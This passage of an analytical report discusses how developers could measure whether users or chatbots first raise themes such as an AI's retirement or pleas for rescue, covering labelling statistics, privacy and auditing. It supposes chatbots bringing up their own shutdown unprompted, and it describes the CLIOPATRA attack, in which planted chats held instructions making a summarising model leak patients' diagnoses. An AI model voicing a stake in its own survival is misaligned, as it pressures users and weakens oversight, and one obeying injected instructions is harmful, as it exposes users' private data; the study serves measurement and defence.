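Recording the speaker would require a new question at the extraction step, while the model still has the whole conversation. This is a small change in kind, since the study of emotional support already asked whether Claude pushed back against the user, a question about what one particular speaker did. For each theme, the model would choose from fixed answers and write no free text. Marta's chat would produce this record:

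| Field | Deprecation | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Does the theme concern an actual AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Who mentioned it first? | Chatbot | User |
| In which turn? | 2 | 3 |
| How did it arise? | Unprompted | Unprompted (the chatbot had mentioned only its retirement) |
| Who first reached level 3, and when? | Nobody | Chatbot, turn 4 |
| Was the theme in the hidden context? | No | No |

Analysts could then use these answers to colour Clio's map of clusters, which they can already colour by other attributes, such as the share of chats in which Claude refused a request. Colouring it by the share in which the chatbot was first to raise its own retirement would show whether this happens mostly in chats about philosophy or also in chats about practical matters such as punctures.

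Outsiders usually can't fill in the last field in the table. The developer has the user's memories, custom instructions and files, and could use a model to check them for the theme without showing them to anyone. The developer would have to include this check deliberately. In its study of emotional support, Anthropic ignored attached files, so if a user had uploaded an article about AI rights and Claude had commented on it, Claude would have appeared to raise the subject unprompted.

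"First" would still mean first in the conversation being analysed. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single chats. In the study of emotional support, users in each category averaged at most 1.15 conversations in the sample, so a user's earlier chats would usually be missing. The attribute therefore also needs an "undetermined" answer.

### Checking the attribute

Artificial chats are a sensible place to start, because whoever generates them knows who, if anyone, raised the topic first. A developer could choose which speaker first mentions it and at which turn, and include cases likely to cause mistakes, such as a question about shutting down a server, a story about a lonely robot, or a topic that comes up in turn 4 and returns in turn 60.

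The developer should also test the attribute on two versions of each chat that differ only in who makes the remark. If the attribute is fair, its answer changes from "user" to "chatbot" every time. This test is worthwhile because the annotating model in the delusion study may have been less reliable on users' messages than on chatbots'.

Artificial chats are tidier than real ones, so people also have to check some real conversations. For the study of emotional support, three raters labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, for instance by submitting feedback. Their labels matched Claude's 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the question. This approach would have to change for a rare theme, because if one chat in 1,000 mentions an AI's retirement, a random 100 will probably contain none.

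Raters need roughly 140 chats that contain the theme to estimate an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 percentage points (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138). A random sample would have to include about 140,000 chats to contain that many. Raters can do much less work by checking chats that the model has flagged, along with a random sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many it misses. People who submit feedback may have unusual conversations, so the accuracy on their chats may not hold for everyone's.

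A model that identifies the first speaker with 90% accuracy can still badly distort the result. Suppose the chatbot goes first in 5% of the chats that contain a theme, and the model names the wrong speaker one time in ten, whoever went first. It will report the chatbot as first in 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of them, nearly three times the true share. A developer who has measured the error rate can correct for this, but publishing the raw count would greatly overstate how often the chatbot goes first.

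### When most of the flags are wrong

Before it can name the speaker, the model has to find the chats that contain the theme, and rarity makes that harder than it sounds. Suppose 0.1% of chats contain it. The model finds 80% of these, a figure known as its recall, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other chats, which is its false-positive rate. In a million chats, the results are:

| | Theme present | Theme absent | Total |
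|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 994,005 | 994,205 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model is right about 99.5% of all the chats, but only 800 of the 5,795 that it flags, or about 14%, contain the theme. In general,

share of flags that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of chats with the theme, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. Better recall hardly helps. With perfect recall, the share would rise only to about 17%. To make 90% of the flags real at the original recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.009%, or one chat in 11,000.

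False alarms also distort the count of who raised the topic first. Suppose the chatbot did so in 200 of the 800 real cases, or 25%. Most false alarms are likely to come from things users write, such as questions about shutting down a computer, so suppose the model labels the user as first in 90% of them. The chatbot then appears to go first in about 700 of the 5,795 flagged chats, or 12%, because most of those chats are false alarms.

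If the developer only wants to know how common the theme is, there is a standard correction:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Here it gives (0.5795% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%), which is the correct 0.1%. But the answer is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. A developer who assumes a rate of 0.45% will get 0.16%, and one who assumes 0.55% will get 0.04%. People would have to check about 76,000 chats without the theme to measure the rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

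A second reading of the flagged chats is more practical. Suppose a stronger model keeps 90% of the real cases and only 2% of the false alarms. That leaves 720 real cases and about 100 false ones, so 88% of the remaining flags are real. The chatbot's apparent share rises from 12% to about 23%, close to the true 25%. But the two readings together find 72% of the real cases, down from 80% with the first reading alone.

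Sharma and colleagues' pipeline similarly uses a first screen that takes little compute and keeps almost 90% of the relevant chats, followed by a stronger model. The gain will be smaller if both models make the same mistakes. For example, two versions of Claude might both mistake a sincere-sounding robot in a short story for the chatbot itself. It would therefore be sensible to use another company's model for the second reading, if privacy rules allow it, or to have people check a sample of chats from users who have agreed to this.

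### Counting labels in order

A developer could also label every turn instead of every conversation, and then discard the text. All that remains is the order of the turns, who wrote each one, and a 1 or a 0 for whether it contains the theme. Four short invented chats might look like this, with U for the user and C for the chatbot:

| Chat | Labels in order | First mention |
|---|---|---|
| A | U0, C1, U1, C1 | Chatbot |
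| B | U1, C1, U0, C0 | User |
| C | U0, C0, U0, C0 | None |
| D | U0, C0, U1, C1 | User |

The first 1 in each row shows who raised the theme, so developers can tell without reading what either side wrote. The user raised it first in two of the three chats that contain it.

That comparison is slightly unfair to users, because they open every conversation and so get the first chance to raise anything. A better measure divides each side's first mentions by the number of its turns that had no earlier mention by either side. Users had six such turns in these four chats and made two first mentions, a rate of 33%. The chatbot had four and made one, a rate of 25%. The gap between them is much narrower on this measure. With millions of chats, the developer could calculate these rates for each turn number and find out whether the chatbot is more likely to raise the theme late in long conversations.

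The developer can use the same file to check whether the other side takes up the theme. In chat A, the chatbot mentioned it and the user's next turn also contained it. If users continue the theme after 60% of the chatbot's first mentions, while the chatbot continues it after nearly all of theirs, users drop the subject more often. The developer could also fit Mehta and colleagues' influence model to these labels, or replace the 1s with levels from 1 to 3 to count escalations.

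As in the delusion study, a false alarm can be mistaken for the first mention. Even if the model wrongly labels only one turn in 1,000, and its errors are independent, about 2% of 20-turn chats without the theme will contain a false first mention. In the earlier example, that is 20 times the number of chats that really contain the theme. The second reading should therefore check the labelled turns in order.

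Counting a first mention only if the other side repeats the theme would bias the result, even though it could save effort because two labels in a row are less likely to be errors. Chatbots usually respond to whatever a user raises, while a user who wants help with a puncture may ignore a chatbot's remark about its own retirement. The rule would therefore exclude more of the chatbot's first mentions than the user's, including the clearest cases of a chatbot bringing up its own future with someone who had no interest in it.

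Once a developer has reliable rates, comparing them over time is probably more informative than any single figure. Suppose the chatbot's rate of first mentions rises from 1 to 3 per 100,000 turns in the week after an update, while the users' rate stays the same. News about a chatbot's retirement would probably have raised the users' rate too, so the developer has good reason to suspect the update and to test the old and new versions on the same conversation prefixes.

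## How far does privacy limit the answer?

Without exposing any user, a developer could publish how often its chatbot is the first to mention its own retirement. Checking that figure is harder, because it requires the wording and history of the conversations, which also make them recognisable. A checker has to read the words to decide whether "I may not be around for the harvest" hints at retirement, and has to look at earlier chats to find out whether the user raised the subject months before.

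A history without text can still identify a person. Suppose a developer releases a row for each user, showing the day each of the four themes first came up and which side raised it. Over 700 days there are 700⁴ × 2⁴ possible rows, or about 3.8 trillion, so almost everyone who has discussed all four themes will have a unique row. A reader who knows from someone's Reddit posts when two of the themes came up could probably find that person's row and read the rest. Giving the month instead of the day reduces the possibilities to about 4.5 million. Removing the dates leaves only 16, but then researchers can't tell whether a first mention came before or after a retirement notice.

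Anthropic says that Clio, its tool for summarising and counting conversations in groups, never analyses a specific person's behaviour. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that combining several studies wouldn't help anyone identify users, because each study draws its own random sample. Anthropic would reconsider if it supported long-term research. The most informative study would follow a theme back through one person's chats, which is long-term research that the current safeguards don't cover.

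### An attack on Clio-style summaries

In *CLIOPATRA* (first released in March 2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested whether an outsider could recover private details from summaries like Clio's. They attacked a local copy of Clio, not the live system. For each test, they mixed an invented medical chat into real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and at least one symptom, and tried to learn the disease by adding chats designed to end up in the same cluster as the patient's. These chats contained instructions meant to make the summarising model include the private detail.

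| Models running the copy of Clio | Other chats | Symptoms known | Patients for whom the attacker named a disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

When the attacker named a disease, it was almost always the right one. Someone guessing from only the age, gender and one symptom was right about 22% of the time, but couldn't tell which guesses to trust.

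The headline 65% comes from running Clio's prompts on models they weren't written for. The 2% is closer to how Anthropic uses the tool, but it represents only two of 100 invented patients, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 7%. Even a 2% rate would be serious for the people affected. In a separate test, Clio's last safeguard, a model that checks summaries for private information, passed all 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted a disease and gave more than half of them the top privacy score.

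Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. It told Annamalai and colleagues that it was exploring better filtering and tighter access to Clio. They doubt that these measures will be enough without a mathematical guarantee.

In August 2026 Anthropic published cluster summaries from three outside studies, after giving privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planting chats impractical because it reveals the sampling dates only afterwards, and the chats would have to be randomly sampled and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance.

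The two tests are compatible because the Imperial team looked for leaks in existing summaries, while Annamalai and colleagues created the conditions for a leak.

A count of first mentions would give an attacker much less to target, because the model would choose "user", "chatbot" or "nobody" instead of writing a summary that could contain a diagnosis. Annamalai and colleagues accept that fixed labels leave less to attack, but point out that a rare combination of labels can still identify someone.

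Staged chats could also distort the count. A campaigner or a critic could stage conversations in which the chatbot begs not to be shut down. But if the developer sampled one chat in 100, someone would have to stage about 5,000 chats to add 50 to the sample.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a developer publishes. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

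Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the protection. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which can be zero.

Suppose three chats contain a plea for rescue, and one of them belongs to Marta, the owner of the bicycle shop. The developer's software adds a random whole number to the count before publishing it. That number is zero with probability 1/3, and each number further from zero, positive or negative, is half as likely as the one before.

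| Published count | Probability with Marta's chat (true count 3) | Probability without it (true count 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

No result is more than twice as likely in one case as in the other, so e^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. If Marta's neighbour thought there was a 50% chance she'd had such a chat, the published count could raise that to at most 67%. This holds even if the neighbour knows about every other chat in the data.

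*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a differentially private alternative to Clio. It adds noise when it forms clusters, measures their size and picks the keywords that describe them. A model then writes each summary from the keywords alone, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the model obeying an instruction to leave out names.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With Claude models and an ε of 25, which is very weak protection, 48% of the diseases that the attacker named were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. Noise sometimes put the wrong disease in the summary.

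### Why rare themes disappear

The noise is the same size whether the true count is three or three million. In Marta's example its standard deviation is 2, which is negligible for recipes but makes the count unreliable for a theme that appears three times.

Rare themes may not even get as far as a count. When software discovers categories in the data, it has to discard those with too few conversations, since the mere appearance of an unusual category could expose someone. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, use this cut-off:

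threshold = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If δ is one in a million, Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is about 4.75, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives a threshold of 48.5. A theme that appears in 30 chats would have about a 3% chance of exceeding that threshold.

Liu and colleagues measured how many topics Urania lost. Without noise, it covered about 91% of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio. Coverage fell to 72% with the weakest privacy setting they tested and 8% with the strongest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. They couldn't tell which topics were lost. A language model judge still chose the private summaries in most comparisons, so a reader might not notice the missing topics.

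But a developer that already knows which theme it is looking for can put "asks someone to save the AI" on a fixed list and count the labelling model's answers. Suppose 200 chats contain the theme and the chatbot raised it first in 50 of them. With an ε of 1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That would typically move the chatbot's 25% share by about half a percentage point, which matters far less than the labelling model's mistakes would.

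Questions about order can also work if the model answers them for each conversation before the software adds noise. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. One question was whether the user had discarded an image and started again with nearly the same prompt, which depends on the order of the turns. The total ε was at most 0.04, which is strong privacy protection, but the noise ruled out precise comparisons of measures such as word counts.

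Asking for the whole sequence of topics works much less well than asking who went first. Chen and colleagues tried it on 10,000 artificial chats with an ε of 10, and their method favoured short sequences and failed to recover long ones. The method treats each complete sequence as a separate category. With 20 topics, there are 160,000 possible sequences of four, so most will be rare even if every topic is common, whereas the question of who went first has only a few possible answers.

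Urania protects each conversation separately, but the people most attached to a chatbot may have hundreds. With an ε of 0.04 per conversation, one chat can make a result at most about 4% more likely. For someone with 300 chats in the data, the worst-case limit is a factor of e^(300 × 0.04), or more than 160,000, which is too loose to guarantee much privacy. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer protect each person instead of each conversation.

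Protecting people requires more noise if each person can add many chats to the count. If the limit is 100 chats per person, the noise has to be 100 times larger, with a standard deviation of about 141 in the earlier example, and the 50 and the 150 become meaningless. Counting each person once per theme brings the noise back down. The published figure could then be more accurate and better protected, but the developer would have to examine individual histories more closely, linking each person's chats internally to find the true first mention.

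### Conversations that developers leave out

Williams and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of model improvement from OpenAI's simulation study. They also excluded temporary chats, chats with file attachments, and traffic from employees, Enterprise customers, the API and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They say their rates best represent the remaining conversations. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers similarly excluded Team, Enterprise and API data.

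These exclusions may matter little for a count of coding errors, but they could matter a lot for intimate conversations, because someone who treats a chatbot as a partner has good reason to opt out. If chatbots plead for their survival mostly in such relationships, a count of who raised the subject first will understate how often the chatbot did.

Leaving out attachments could have the opposite effect. A user who uploads a persona file containing "you fear deletion" has introduced the theme, but the study would miss it. The study would also miss people who rebuilt their GPT-4o companions through the API, who are probably among the most attached users.

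Temporary chats probably matter less for long relationships, since ChatGPT doesn't create memories from them. But people may use them for a single conversation they would be embarrassed to keep.

Suppose 10,000 conversations contain talk of rescue, and the developer can analyse 6,000 of them. The chatbot raised it first in 600 of those, or 10%. If it also did so in 30% of the 4,000 excluded conversations, the true share is 18%. With no information about the excluded conversations, the developer can say only that the true share is between 6% and 46%. A larger sample of the kinds of conversation it may analyse wouldn't narrow that range, so a developer should publish which kinds it excludes and, where it can, how many conversations that removes.

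### Legal limits

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data about health, sex life, political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. Companies generally can't process such data unless the person gives explicit consent or another specific exception applies, such as the one for research with legal safeguards. Long conversations with a companion chatbot may well cover several of these subjects. A sincere belief that AI systems deserve rights might count as a political opinion or a philosophical belief.

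Truly anonymous data falls outside the regulation, but a developer still needs a legal basis for the analysis that produces it. For its data releases, Anthropic uses three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. The data must not single out one person, match information about that person held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about them. A table showing how often the user or the chatbot raised these topics first, across thousands of users, could meet all three criteria, but the rows of dated first mentions would single out individual users.

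Anthropic also borrows a test from Britain's data protection regulator, based on a hypothetical intruder who is competent, motivated and uses any public source. The minimum acceptable group size depends on the subject. In the company's example, narrowing a cluster to twenty real people is far worse if the cluster is about ending a relationship than if it is about swimming. A plea from a chatbot that someone considers a spouse is closer to the relationship example.

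If a developer stores years of linked chats to trace first mentions, governments and litigants could obtain them with a court order. A judge has already ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations in the copyright case. Sam Altman has called for a legal privilege for conversations with AI, like the one that protects what people tell a doctor or lawyer. This could restrict what the authorities may demand, and people might then be more willing to let researchers study their chats, but it wouldn't determine what the developer itself may analyse.

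### Who can check a developer's count?

A company accused of building a manipulative chatbot would rather find that users bring up AI rights themselves. It also decides what question to ask and which traffic to exclude. Its figures may still be correct, but outsiders cannot repeat the count because the company holds the only copy of the evidence.

One partial remedy is for the company to register the wording of its first-mention question and its list of exclusions in advance. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses for their study of GPT-5.4 and then reported that the results did not support the first.

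Anthropic (2026) let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR design their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams received totals and cluster descriptions but never saw a conversation. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the teams were otherwise free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic altered or removed fewer than 5% of the categories in each study, except that it withheld all results for one Oxford question because the wording had probably caused errors in the model's answers.

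That question shows the risk of counting first mentions this way. Anthropic concedes that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also found that a model will give an answer when forced to, so if the only choices are "user" and "chatbot", it will pick one even when neither raised the topic.

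Some themes may also be too rare to publish. If one chat in 10,000 contains a plea for rescue, a sample of 250,000 will have about 25, which could easily fall below the minimum for publication. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial audit. Higher minimums will protect users better but hide more rare themes.

Assessors who work inside the companies might see more. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's first exercise of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. But the exercise examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use themselves, not customers' conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI announced further arrangements for outside assessors in October and November 2026. Those assessors could check a first-mention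 count only if the agreements include access to users' chats, which is far more sensitive than access to a model.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful chats with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They want borderline cases included, even where nobody reported harm. Such cases would be especially useful for studying who raised a topic first, because the Stanford logs come only from people who did report harm. The team, which received a gift from OpenAI, also argues that companies should publish their safety results whatever they find.

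Privacy is a strong reason not to release such chats, but a weaker reason not to let approved people read them in a secure setting. Removing the names from a conversation of 5,000 messages rarely makes it anonymous, and Moore and colleagues are not releasing their own logs in full. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers accept that privacy concerns could also prevent developers from using filters to detect harmful chats. Consent would help, but a company would have to ask a wider group than the people its software had flagged, because asking only them would reveal that it considered their chats possibly delusional.

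That group needn't be enormous, because raters need only about 140 chats containing the theme to check the labelling model. The people who agree may not be typical, as with donated logs, but here outsiders could compare the developer's labels with what the user and the chatbot wrote.
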